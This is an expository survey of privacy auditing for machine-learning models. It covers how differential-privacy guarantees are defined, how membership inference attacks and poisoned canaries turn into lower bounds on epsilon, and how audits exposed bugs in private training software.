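# Privacy auditing of deployed models: from many training runs to one, and why membership must be randomized

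## Differential privacy and what an audit can show

A privacy audit is a statistical test of how much a machine-learning model reveals about individual examples in its training data. The auditor attacks the model, counts how often the attack succeeds, and converts the count into a number on the scale of differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy for computations on personal data. Developers use audits to check training software designed to protect privacy, and researchers use them to measure leakage from models without such protection.

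Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, further trained an existing language model on 378,035 clinical notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. They then prompted it with details that an appointment reminder might contain: a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor's name and practice location. The model reproduced passages from that patient's notes word for word in 95.9 percent of its outputs, although 36 percent of the matching text was template wording. The outputs also revealed diagnoses. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they distinguished patients with an abortion on record from those without with a score of 0.91, and patients with HIV from those without with a score of 0.82.

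An attacker may not need any text to learn something sensitive about a person. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* gives the example of a model that predicts from blood tests how well a cancer immunotherapy will work. Anyone who learns that a person's data was used to train it learns that the person has cancer. The same discovery may be harmless for a model trained on the general population. Ronaghi and colleagues included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis in their training set, so presence alone would also be informative there.

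An audit therefore focuses on whether someone who sees the model can tell if a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who can extract a record from a model can also tell that the record was there, so a limit on how well attackers can detect membership also limits more ambitious attacks.

### The definition

Let M be a randomized algorithm, such as a training procedure that takes in a dataset and puts out a model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one person's data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy (DP) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

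Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The datasets in this formula are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the randomness of the algorithm, such as the noise it adds (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019, *Gaussian Differential Privacy*). The inequality compares the chances of outputs that the training procedure could have produced, so ε describes the procedure and not any one finished model. The term δ is a small allowance for events that break the e^ε limit. Practitioners often set it below one divided by the number of records (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*). The case δ = 0 is called pure DP.

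ε is easiest to read as a limit on odds. If δ = 0 and an attacker already knows every other record in the dataset, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds that a given person is in the data by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 2,981 for ε = 8. An attacker who starts out thinking the probability is 1 percent can reach at most about 2.7 percent when ε = 1, but about 97 percent when ε = 8. A guarantee of ε = 8 therefore allows near certainty about a person's presence, though it does not imply that any attack achieves it.

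DP does not prevent a model from revealing facts about a person that it would have revealed without that person's data. If a model learns from thousands of patients that a certain drug usually indicates HIV, it can reveal the likely diagnosis of someone who takes the drug but never appeared in the training set. Because a model can infer some diagnoses from age and sex alone, Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it and attributed only the difference to training.

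The standard way to train a neural network with a DP guarantee is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent computes, for a small batch of examples, the direction in which the model's parameters should move to reduce its errors (the gradient), and then moves them. DP-SGD proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, in which each training example appears independently with probability q.
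2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a threshold c to length c.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Move the parameters according to the noisy sum, and return to the first step.

Clipping limits how much a single example can change the model at each step, and the noise hides a change of that size. Choosing batches at random also helps, because an example has no effect on an update when it isn't in the batch. Programs called privacy accountants add up the leakage over all the steps to compute the guarantee for the whole run.

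### From an attack to a bound on ε

A membership inference attack examines a model to guess whether a given example was in its training data. Shokri and colleagues coined the name in 2017, although *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) notes that geneticists had studied similar attacks earlier. A simple attack computes the model's loss on the example, which measures how badly the model predicts it. Models tend to do better on examples they have trained on, so the attacker guesses "member" when the loss is below some threshold.

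Two rates describe such an attack. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the attacker guesses "member" when the example was in the training data. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of the same guess when it was not. Now let S be the set of all models that would lead this attacker to guess "member". If D contains the example and D′ does not, then TPR = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and FPR = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. With δ = 0, the definition of DP becomes

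TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR, and therefore ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR).

An attack that correctly identifies 40 percent of members and wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members shows that ε is at least ln(0.40/0.01), or about 3.7. If δ is positive, the auditor subtracts it from the true positive rate before dividing by the false positive rate.

The definition also holds with the two datasets exchanged and with the guess "non-member" in place of "member". This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR), so ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)). The auditor may use whichever bound is larger. Suppose an attack correctly identifies 99 percent of members but also labels half of the non-members as members. The ratio of TPR to FPR gives only ε ≥ 0.7, while the other inequality gives ε ≥ 3.9, because the attack's "non-member" guesses are almost always right.

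Average accuracy can hide a serious leak. When members and non-members are equally common, an attack with a TPR of 5 percent and an FPR of 0.1 percent is right in about 52 percent of cases, which is close to guessing. Yet it implies ε ≥ ln 50, or about 3.9. The attack picks out only a few people, but it does so with high confidence. Research on membership inference therefore now concentrates on the TPR at low FPRs.

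Accuracy does lead to a bound of its own when a fair coin decides whether the example goes into the training data. The attacker's chance of being right is then A = ½ · TPR + ½ · (1 − FPR). Adding the two inequalities for pure DP gives 2A ≤ e^ε · (2 − 2A), which rearranges to

A ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

For ε = 1, no attack can guess the coin correctly more than 73 percent of the time. For ε = 8, the limit is 99.97 percent. These limits cannot be lowered, because they are reached by randomized response, which publishes the true result of the flip with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite result otherwise. Conversely, if an attack has true accuracy A, then ε ≥ ln(A/(1 − A)), so an accuracy of 75 percent means an ε of at least 1.1.

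### The whole trade-off curve

An attacker can usually choose how cautious to be. A stricter threshold lowers the FPR and also lowers the TPR. The trade-off curve records the best that any attacker can do: for each false positive rate α, it gives the lowest false negative rate (1 − TPR) that any attack can reach without exceeding α. A higher curve means more privacy. Dong and colleagues used this curve to generalize DP. An algorithm satisfies f-DP if its trade-off curve lies on or above a given function f for every pair of neighboring datasets. The original definition corresponds to one particular f, made of straight segments:

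f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}.

Gaussian DP is the case of f-DP that fits algorithms with Gaussian noise, and it has a single parameter, μ. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling whether a person is in the data is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or from one with mean μ, both with variance 1. In symbols, the curve is

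G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If μ = 1 and the FPR is 5 percent, the attacker guesses "member" when the draw exceeds 1.645, because a standard normal variable exceeds that value with probability 5 percent. A draw with mean 1 exceeds it with probability of about 26 percent, so no attack on this algorithm can catch more than about 26 percent of members at that FPR. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, use the same example and show that the limit at this FPR equals that of pure DP with ε ≈ 1.65. The equivalent ε rises to about 2.2 at an FPR of 1 percent and keeps rising without limit as the FPR falls, so no finite ε describes Gaussian noise with δ = 0. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline.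 At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to 7 percent, which they consider basically no privacy.

If every example took part in every step of DP-SGD, each step would satisfy Gaussian DP with μ = 1/σ, because one example can change the sum of clipped gradients by at most c and the noise has standard deviation σc. The squares of the μ values add up over steps, so T steps would give μ = √T/σ. Choosing batches at random gives a stronger guarantee, which the privacy accountant computes.

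The curve matters for audits because a single pair (ε, δ) can describe it badly. Gomez and colleagues examined a DP-SGD run whose true curve limits the TPR to 61 percent at an FPR of 10 percent. Someone who knew only the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ would have to allow for a TPR of 99.95 percent, which corresponds to an ε above 7. Even the best possible attack at that FPR would prove only ε ≥ ln 6.1, or about 1.8. An auditor could blame the attack for the gap between these two values of ε, when much of it comes from reducing the curve to a single pair. Comparing ε across different values of δ can also mislead, because a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

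The best-known case is the 2020 US Census, for which the Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for its redistricting data. Taken literally, this number allows almost any attack to succeed. Terada and colleagues instead used the guarantee from which the Bureau had derived it and found limits equal to those of pure DP with ε = 4.25 at an FPR of 1 percent and ε = 2.94 at 5 percent. These values are much lower but not especially reassuring, because by the inequalities above, an ε of 4.25 at an FPR of 1 percent still allows a TPR of up to 70 percent.

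### Upper bounds from proofs, lower bounds from audits

A DP algorithm comes with a mathematical proof that its ε is no larger than some value. An audit uses a successful attack to show that ε is no smaller than some value. If the audit's lower bound exceeds the proven upper bound, either the proof or the software contains an error. Such errors are common enough to justify auditing. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) list bugs in implementations of DP-SGD, private synthetic data generation and simpler methods. Some of these bugs destroyed the privacy guarantee completely.

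An auditor sees only a finite number of guesses, so the lower bound needs a confidence level. Steinke and colleagues use 95 percent, by analogy with the usual p < 0.05 in science. An audit is valid at that level if its lower bound exceeds the true ε in at most 5 percent of repetitions. To obtain the bound, auditors suppose that the algorithm has a certain ε, calculate how likely the attack would then be to do at least as well as it did, and report the largest ε they can reject. A procedure that always reports ε ≥ 0 is valid but useless, so an audit should also be tight, meaning that its lower bound is close to the true ε.

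A low audit result does not show that a model is safe. The attack may have been poor, and a better one might succeed. The auditor may also have tested the wrong examples, since DP's guarantee covers every person in every possible dataset, including the unusual patient whose record the model memorizes most easily. Even with a perfect attack, a small sample limits the result. Suppose an auditor correctly guesses 100 independent fair coin flips. An algorithm with ε = 3.49 would allow up to 97.05 percent accuracy on each flip, and at that accuracy the probability of 100 correct guesses in a row would be 5 percent. Even if the algorithm had published its training data, the auditor could therefore report only ε ≥ 3.49 with 95 percent confidence.

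An audit's confidence level limits the risk of a false alarm but not the risk of a missed leak. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write at one point that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured, at some level of confidence, that the software satisfies it. They make the same point themselves when they discuss tightness, noting that a loose audit that passes software leaking twice as much as it should is of little help in finding bugs.

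### How an audit proceeds

Audits that provide this kind of proof are interventional, meaning that the auditor controls which examples are members. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) divides them into three steps. First, the auditor assigns membership at random and runs the training algorithm on the resulting dataset. Examples whose inclusion is randomized in this way are called canaries, and auditors often construct them to be easy to detect. Second, the auditor carries out a membership inference attack, guessing whether each canary was included or abstaining where the evidence is weak. Third, the auditor compares the guesses with the actual assignments and tests whether that many correct guesses are plausible under the claimed guarantee. A Multi-Run audit repeats the training many times for a chosen example, while a One-Run audit trains once with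 many canaries. Both rely on random assignment because it ensures that only the model can link a canary to its assignment.

Results also depend on what the auditor can see. A white-box auditor has access to the model's parameters after every training step. Against DP-SGD, such an auditor can compare each noisy update with the gradient of a canary and check whether the two point in the same direction. A black-box auditor sees only the final model, or only its answers to queries, and usually has to work with the loss. (Usage varies, and elsewhere in machine learning "white-box" often means access to the final parameters alone.)

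Most outsiders have only black-box access, but the usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model. Annamalai and colleagues explain that researchers do not know how to prove the guarantee without this assumption. A low result from a black-box audit could therefore mean that the attack was weak or that hiding the intermediate models gives real protection the proof does not count, and the audit alone cannot show which.

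Cebere and colleagues point out that an auditor can treat the training procedure as a black box and apply the same test to a model trained without any privacy protection. There is then no proven upper bound on ε to compare with the result, and the true ε may be infinite. For example, if training has no randomness and adding one record changes the final model, some output has probability 1 with the record and 0 without it. The audit still gives a valid lower bound on ε. However, the auditor must control part of the training data, because the random assignment has to happen before training begins.

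## Experiments that train many models with and without one example

A Multi-Run audit runs an algorithm many times with a chosen example in the dataset and many times without it, then compares how often an output that suggests the example was present appears in each case. Researchers first used these audits on short programs that publish statistics, which a computer can run hundreds of thousands of times in seconds. Neural networks take far longer to train, so their auditors used only hundreds or thousands of runs, and the number of runs limits how large a leak they can prove.

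### Counterexamples for simple algorithms

Annamalai and colleagues trace DP auditing back to 2013. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced an influential early tool in *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* to help developers catch mistakes before spending time on a proof. Such mistakes were common even among experts. The sparse vector technique, for example, reports which queries in a series have answers above a threshold, and researchers had published several versions that violate their claimed privacy guarantees.

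A counterexample to a DP claim consists of two neighboring inputs and a set of outputs whose probabilities on the two inputs differ by more than the claim allows. The tool tries short inputs, such as the query answers [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] and [0, 2, 2, 2, 2], so that a developer can trace them through the code by hand. It runs the algorithm 100,000 times on each input and picks the set of outputs that shows the strongest apparent violation. Searching many candidates will turn up some apparent violations by chance, so the tool then runs the algorithm another 500,000 times on each input and tests only the candidate it picked, using only the new outputs.

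Suppose the output falls in the chosen set c₁ times on the first input and c₂ times on the second. The tool keeps each of the c₁ hits with probability e^(−ε). If the output is exactly e^ε times as likely to fall in the set on the first input as on the second, the number of hits that remain has the same distribution as c₂. If significantly more than c₂ remain, the algorithm does not satisfy ε-DP. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, gives the p-value.

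Ding and colleagues tried the tool on algorithms whose true ε they knew. One faulty version of the sparse vector technique had a claimed ε of 0.2 but a true ε of 0.35, and the tool rejected values up to about 0.3. They also tested a program that publishes a histogram with noise of scale ε instead of 1/ε, a mistake a beginner might make. With a claimed ε of 0.2, the program's true ε was 5, and the tool rejected the claim. With a claimed ε of 1.5, the mistake made the program more private than claimed, and the tool correctly did not reject it. Tests took 23 seconds or less on average. However, the tool handles only pure DP, and it ignores outputs too rare to count reliably, so it can miss rare violations.

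### Standard attacks on private models

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, measured leakage from trained models, though they did not compare training with and without a single example. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks with noisy gradients on 10,000 records, then ran existing membership inference attacks on those records and on 10,000 non-members. They repeated each experiment five times. They measured leakage as TPR − FPR, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, and compared it with a theoretical limit of e^ε − 1.

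They found a "huge gap" between the theoretical limit on leakage and the leakage that attacks achieved. In most of their experiments, as ε increased, the limit passed 1, the largest leakage possible, before any attack had measurable success. Their neural networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, leaked the most, but even with ε = 1,000, the better attack reached a leakage of only about 0.40.

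Part of this gap comes from the limit they used, e^ε − 1, which exceeds 1, the largest possible value of TPR − FPR, once ε exceeds 0.69. The bound on accuracy for a fair coin flip implies a tighter limit, TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which at ε = 1 is 0.46 instead of 1.72. Most of the gap remains even with the tighter limit. A leakage of 0.40 means an accuracy of about 70 percent, which is possible with an ε of only 0.85.

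These experiments could not show whether the theory overstated the privacy loss or the attacks were weak. The attacks targeted ordinary records and averaged over them, whereas DP covers the record that is easiest to detect. Guesses about thousands of records in one model are also not independent, because they all depend on the same training run. Steinke and colleagues note that until 2023, auditors who attacked many examples per run had to assume independence without proof.

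### The Multi-Run procedure

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, avoided that obstacle by getting only one guess from each trained model. They also replaced ordinary records with poisoned examples, meaning examples built to have an unusual effect on the model. With small variations, later Multi-Run audits follow the same procedure:

1. Choose a dataset D and an example x, and let D′ be the same dataset with x added. (Jagielski and colleagues put x in place of an existing example, which gives a slightly different definition of neighboring datasets.)
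2. Train some preliminary models on each dataset and use them to choose a decision rule, such as "guess that x was in the data if the model's loss on x is below 2.64". Then discard these models.
3. Train a fixed number of new models on each dataset, with fresh randomness in every run.
4. Apply the rule to each new model, and count the true positives among the models trained with x and the false positives among those trained without it.
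5. Compute a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper confidence limit for the FPR.
6. Report ε ≥ ln((TPR_low − δ)/FPR_high).

The auditor controls membership in every run, so the two groups of models differ systematically only in whether they were trained on x. Discarding the preliminary models serves the same purpose as the fresh runs in Ding and colleagues' tool. A threshold may suit one batch of models by chance, and testing it on a new batch keeps that chance fit from inflating the result.

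The confidence limits matter because small counts can produce enormous ratios. If an attack flags one of 1,000 models trained with x and none of those trained without it, the raw ratio of TPR to FPR is infinite, yet a single false positive would eliminate the evidence. Auditors therefore use Clopper–Pearson limits, which are calculated from exact binomial probabilities. The lower limit on the TPR is the rate at which the attack would have a 2.5 percent chance of flagging at least as many models trained with x as it did. The upper limit on the FPR is the rate at which it would have a 2.5 percent chance of flagging no more models trained without x than it did. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5 percent of the time, so both hold together with at least 95 percent confidence.

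Suppose now that an attack makes no mistakes. It flags all 500 models trained with x and none of the 500 trained without it. The lower limit on the TPR solves p^500 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.9926. The upper limit on the FPR solves (1 − p)^500 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.0074. With δ = 0, the audit certifies only

ε ≥ ln(0.9926/0.0074) ≈ 4.9.

Jagielski and colleagues asked for 99 percent confidence, which lowers the cap to 4.54.

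Training more models raises this cap slowly. With n models on each side and 95 percent confidence, the cap is roughly ln(n/3.7), so doubling the number of models adds about 0.7. With a thousand models on each side, the cap is about 5.6. To certify ε = 8, an auditor would need about 11,000 models on each side and an attack that never made a mistake.

### Poisoned examples against DP-SGD

Jagielski and colleagues began with a known poisoning attack, the backdoor, in which the attacker puts a small pattern in the corner of an image and gives the image a wrong label. It failed almost completely against DP-SGD. On a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the best lower bound it certified was ε ≥ 0.11, even when training clipped gradients but added no noise and so had no finite privacy guarantee.

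The attack fails because a backdoored image works by producing a large gradient, and after clipping only the gradient's direction can set it apart. The researchers therefore designed an attack called ClipBKD, which finds the direction in which the training data vary least and places the poisoned example along it. Other examples hardly change the model in that direction, so even a small change is noticeable. The attack then gives the example the label that the model considers least likely, which makes its gradient as large as possible before clipping.

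An auditor can also insert several copies of the poisoned example. If ε limits the effect of one example, k examples together can change the odds by a factor of up to e^(kε), so the auditor has to divide the final bound by k. Eight copies are easier to detect than one, but they lower the cap from 4.54 to 0.57. Jagielski and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight copies and reported the best result. Each bound held with 99 percent confidence, but picking the best of four can reduce that to 96 percent unless the auditor uses separate models to make the choice.

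ClipBKD gave much higher lower bounds on ε than earlier attacks, but they were still well below the proven upper bounds. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, it certified ε ≥ 0.46 for a neural network with a proven ε of 4, while a standard membership inference attack gave 0.04. In settings with a finite guarantee, most of the bounds were within a factor of about 12 of the proven value. Without noise, and with every Fashion-MNIST model starting from the same parameters, the attack was perfect and its bound reached the cap of 4.54.

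The certified bound depended heavily on the starting parameters. In one Fashion-MNIST setting with a proven ε of 4, the bound was 0.89 when every run began from the same parameters, but 0.08 when each began from random ones, as is usual in practice. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any fixed starting point, so it does not account for this randomness. The randomness may provide real protection, or it may only have made this particular attack harder.

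### How much power the attacker needs

The gap between 0.46 and 4 could again be due to a weak attack or a proof that overestimated the privacy loss. The proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker with powers that few real attackers have. To try to distinguish the two explanations, *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) gave the attacker those powers a few at a time and measured the bound at each stage. Most of the experiments used 1,000 trials.

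| What the attacker sees | What the attacker adds | Certified ε | Share of proven ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final model's answers | An ordinary example | 0.31 of 4 (CIFAR-10 images) | 8% |
| The final model | A poisoned example | Not stated as a single figure | Roughly 10% |
| Every intermediate model | A poisoned example | 0.25 of 2 (shopping records) | 13% |
| Every intermediate model | A new poisoned example at each step | 0.37 of 2 (shopping records) | 19% |
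| Every intermediate model | A gradient of the attacker's choosing | 0.3 of 1 | 30% |
| Every intermediate model | A chosen gradient, in a dataset the attacker also designed | 3.6 of 4 | 90% |

The rows use different datasets and values of ε, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Seeing the intermediate models helped the attacker surprisingly little as long as the poisoned example stayed the same. The design of that example also seems to have mattered less than expected, since *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) later found that a poisoning attack from this study and ClipBKD performed about equally well on DP-SGD. The bound came close to the theoretical value only when the attacker could choose both the gradient and the rest of the training data.

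An attacker can also insert a gradient directly, without an image or a record. In the attack by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker watches the first training steps, finds parameters that barely change, and inserts a gradient that pushes half of them up and half of them down. The gradient's length equals the clipping threshold, so clipping leaves it intact. The attacker then adds up how far those parameters moved in the expected directions to decide whether training included the gradient. The sum is mostly Gaussian noise, centered at zero without the gradient and at a larger value with it. Gaussian DP is based on this same problem of telling apart two Gaussians that differ only in their mean.

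The remaining obstacle is that ordinary examples also move the chosen parameters. Nasr and colleagues therefore labeled random inputs with the untrained model's own predictions, so that the model had almost nothing to learn from them. They also set the learning rate to zero so that the noise could not change the model. DP-SGD's guarantee still applies because it covers any dataset and any learning rate. They repeated the experiment a million times and obtained the bound of 3.6, against a proven ε of 4.

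For years, researchers had found better ways to calculate the ε of DP-SGD, and each one made the same trained model seem more private. A bound of 3.6 leaves little room for further improvement unless a proof assumes a weaker attacker. The bound is much less informative about actual models than about the theory, because a network with a learning rate of zero never learns anything. The intermediate cases can occur in practice, however. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending in gradients, so a malicious participant can choose a gradient and see the intermediate models.

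For the weakest attacker, Nasr and colleagues discuss the same two explanations, a weak attack and a loose proof, but much of the gap between the reported bound of 0.31 and the guarantee of 4 may come from the small number of models. Against CIFAR-10 models with ε = 4, the attack had a TPR of 1.7 percent and an FPR of 0.2 percent, or about 17 true positives and 2 false positives per 1,000 models. The ratio of these rates is 8.5, which corresponds to ε ≈ 2.1. With so few events, however, the TPR could be as low as 0.99 percent and the FPR as high as 0.72 percent, and those limits give the bound of 0.31. Nasr and colleagues also call the chosen-gradient attack "almost tight" at ε = 1, although its bound of 0.3 is less than a third of the guarantee.

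### Refuting a published guarantee

An audit with modest powers can still expose a serious error. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) examined Backpropagation Clipping, a private training method whose inventors had released their code. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the code produced models with 98.9 percent accuracy and a claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The claimed guarantee was about 30 times better than the previous best.

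Tramèr and colleagues added a single image to the training set, a digit with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. To choose it, they trained 1,000 models with each of 25 candidate images, plus 1,000 without any added image. The attack needed only the final model's loss on the added image, and they trained another 2,000 models to choose the loss threshold. After discarding all of these models, they trained 100,000 with the image and 100,000 without it.

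The loss fell below the threshold in 4,922 of the models trained with the image and in 174 of those trained without it. If the claimed guarantee had been true, an FPR of 0.174 percent would have allowed a TPR of at most 0.22 percent, but the observed TPR was 4.9 percent. The researchers set the confidence limits so strictly that the chance of an error was below one in ten billion. These limits put the TPR above 4.491 percent and the FPR below 0.274 percent. Therefore

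ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) ≈ 2.8,

which is 13 times the claimed value.

This kind of audit proves that an error exists but does not locate it. Tramèr and colleagues found the cause by reading the code. The program averaged the loss over each batch before clipping, which divided every example's contribution by the batch size. It then divided by the batch size again when it calculated how much noise to add. The noise was therefore too small by a factor of the batch size, which was 4,096 in the audited configuration. The method's inventors acknowledged the error and began increasing the noise, which makes the models considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software for private training.

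They also propose a check that requires no repeated training. If one example can change the gradient of a batch by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B examples cannot be longer than B · s. The faulty code failed this test. Such checks catch only errors that someone has anticipated, whereas an audit can reveal a leak whose cause nobody suspects. But the audit's weak attack succeeded only because the error was large. The weakest attackers of Nasr and colleagues could certify little against correct software, so a program that added slightly too little noise would probably have passed the audit.

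### The cost in trained models

Tramèr and colleagues trained more than 250,000 models, a number they call absurd. They calculate that 1,000 models, trained in about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99 percent confidence. They trained the rest to raise the bound and produce a cleaner graph.

Eight hours is a short time for checking software, but MNIST models are tiny, and one processor can train two per minute. Jagielski and colleagues needed 1,000 models to choose a threshold and another 1,000 to measure the leakage, all for one configuration of a two-layer network. Nasr and colleagues used 3,000 processor hours for the experiments with their weakest attacker. If a model takes a day to train on one processor, training it 1,000 times would take almost three years of processor time, and the result would still describe only one poisoned example.

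Two lines of work tried to reduce this computation. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) extracted much more evidence from each run and reported tight estimates on standard datasets with about twice the usual computation. Steinke and colleagues still relied on many independent coin flips for evidence, but made them all in one training run.

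## Tighter bounds from repeated training

A Multi-Run audit can produce a bound far below the proven ε because its statistical analysis of the counts is weak or because its attack is poor. Better statistical analysis cut the number of training runs needed from thousands to two for an auditor who sees every training step. When the auditor sees only the final model, better attacks have brought the bounds closer to the proven values. But some published figures are too high because the auditors picked the most favorable threshold after seeing the results.

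### More from the same counts

An audit with separate Clopper–Pearson limits combines the lowest plausible TPR with the highest plausible FPR, although chance rarely distorts both that much at once. In *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Lu, Munoz and colleagues instead bound the ratio of the two rates directly, using the Katz interval. For Nasr and colleagues' weakest attacker, this raises the lower bound on ε from 0.31 to about 0.68. However, the Katz interval relies on an approximation that is doubtful here because there are only two false positives, and it assumes δ = 0.

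Lu and colleagues also used more information from each model than earlier audits, which reduced a model to a single number, such as its loss on the poisoned example. Their framework describes a model by a list of numbers, such as all the coefficients of a logistic regression, and trains a classifier to tell from the list whether the poisoned example was in the data. For simple models, they used 10,000 training runs on each dataset to build the classifier and 10,000 new ones to compute the bound. The bound sometimes came within a factor of two of the claimed ε.

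The framework also exposed a leak in diffprivlib, IBM's library of private algorithms. One of its classifiers published a noisy count of the records in each category but forced the counts to add up to the true total. Anyone who added them up could tell whether the dataset had gained or lost a record, so the noise failed to hide whether a person's record was included.

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, estimate the two error rates jointly. Their method calculates how probable each pair of rates is, given the counts and a neutral prior. It then adds up the probability of all the pairs that a given ε would allow, which gives a probability distribution for ε. In one example, an attack catches 65 of 100 members and wrongly flags 25 of 100 non-members. Separate limits on the two rates give a 90 percent interval for ε of 0.30 to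 1.49, and the joint calculation narrows it to 0.52 to 1.27. The joint method needs about 500 runs instead of 1,500 to estimate ε to within 0.15 for an attack with 60 percent accuracy.

Even a threefold reduction leaves hundreds of training runs, and the intervals can remain very wide. With 1,000 guesses about a language model fine-tuned with ε = 4, the Clopper–Pearson interval for ε ran from zero to infinity, while the Bayesian interval ran from 0.22 to 7.0. The upper end of the Bayesian interval applies only to this attack. The interval also depends on the choice of prior and does not guarantee a maximum error rate across audits.

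### Assuming a Gaussian curve

These methods assume nothing about the algorithm, so an auditor can learn about rare outcomes only by observing them. For example, an algorithm with Gaussian noise and μ = 1 has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. To prove that value by counting, the auditor needs outcomes that are about 80 (e^4.4) times as likely with the canary as without it. These occur in about 5 of every 100,000 models trained with the canary and 5 of every 10 million trained without it, so the auditor would need tens of millions of runs.

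*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, avoids this cost by using what the auditor already knows about the algorithm. If the noise is Gaussian, one point on the trade-off curve determines the whole curve. The auditor takes upper confidence limits for the two error rates and computes

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR_high) − Φ⁻¹(FNR_high),

where FNR is the false negative rate. The corresponding ε is the solution of

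δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Suppose the auditor of the algorithm with μ = 1 trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and sets the threshold halfway between the two means. Both error rates will be about 31 percent, with upper limits of about 34 percent. Direct counting then gives ε ≥ ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.7, and a well-chosen stricter threshold raises this only to about 1.4. The Gaussian formula gives μ ≥ 0.83, which corresponds to ε ≥ 3.5. In the artificial setting used in the earlier study by Nasr and colleagues, the Gaussian method needed 1,000 observations for a tight bound, compared with 100 million for direct counting.

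Most of that bound is an inference about outcomes the auditor never saw. The inference is sound when the auditor is testing a claim that an algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP, because a single pair of error rates can refute the claim. It is much weaker when the shape of the trade-off curve is unknown. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues also trained models with clipping but no noise, 1,000 with a canary and 1,000 without, and reported bounds between 23.4 and 41.0. Direct counting with that many models cannot give a bound above about 5.6. The rest comes from assuming a Gaussian curve, and training without Gaussian noise does not justify that assumption.

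### Every training step as an observation

A white-box auditor can make guesses before training ends. At each step, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues draw two batches and add a canary gradient to one of them. This gradient is zero in every coordinate except one, where it equals the clipping threshold. The auditor then reads that coordinate in both noisy gradient sums. Ordinary examples barely affect it because their gradients are spread over very many coordinates. After rescaling, the value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 without the canary and mean 1 with it. A run of 2,500 steps gives 2,500 observations with the canary and 2,500 without.

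The observations show how much noise a training step actually adds. A privacy accountant then computes the ε that this noise implies for the whole run, including the effect of random batches. The table compares the statistical methods on white-box audits of the same kind of network, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Proven ε = 1 | Proven ε = 4 | Proven ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, separate limits | 0.41 | 1.37 | 3.63 |
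| Direct, Katz interval (δ = 0) | 0.49 | 1.65 | 4.17 |
| Direct, Bayesian | 0.62 | 2.65 | 5.07 |
| Trade-off curve, separate limits | 0.75 | 3.40 | 5.80 |
| Trade-off curve, Bayesian | 0.95 | 3.73 | 7.09 |

Using the curve helped more than changing the type of interval. The results were similar for shopping records and for images made of random pixels. Leakage hardly seems to depend on the dataset when the attacker is this strong, although Lu and colleagues had suggested that it does.

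Tighter bounds can expose small errors. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues deliberately added too little noise to a training step with a claimed ε of 1.27. Their method detected the violation when the true ε was 1.57, while the older methods missed it even at 2.17. In another test, the program clipped the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. All the methods detected a violation, but the older ones gave lower bounds on ε of less than 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. The new method gave a lower bound above 35.

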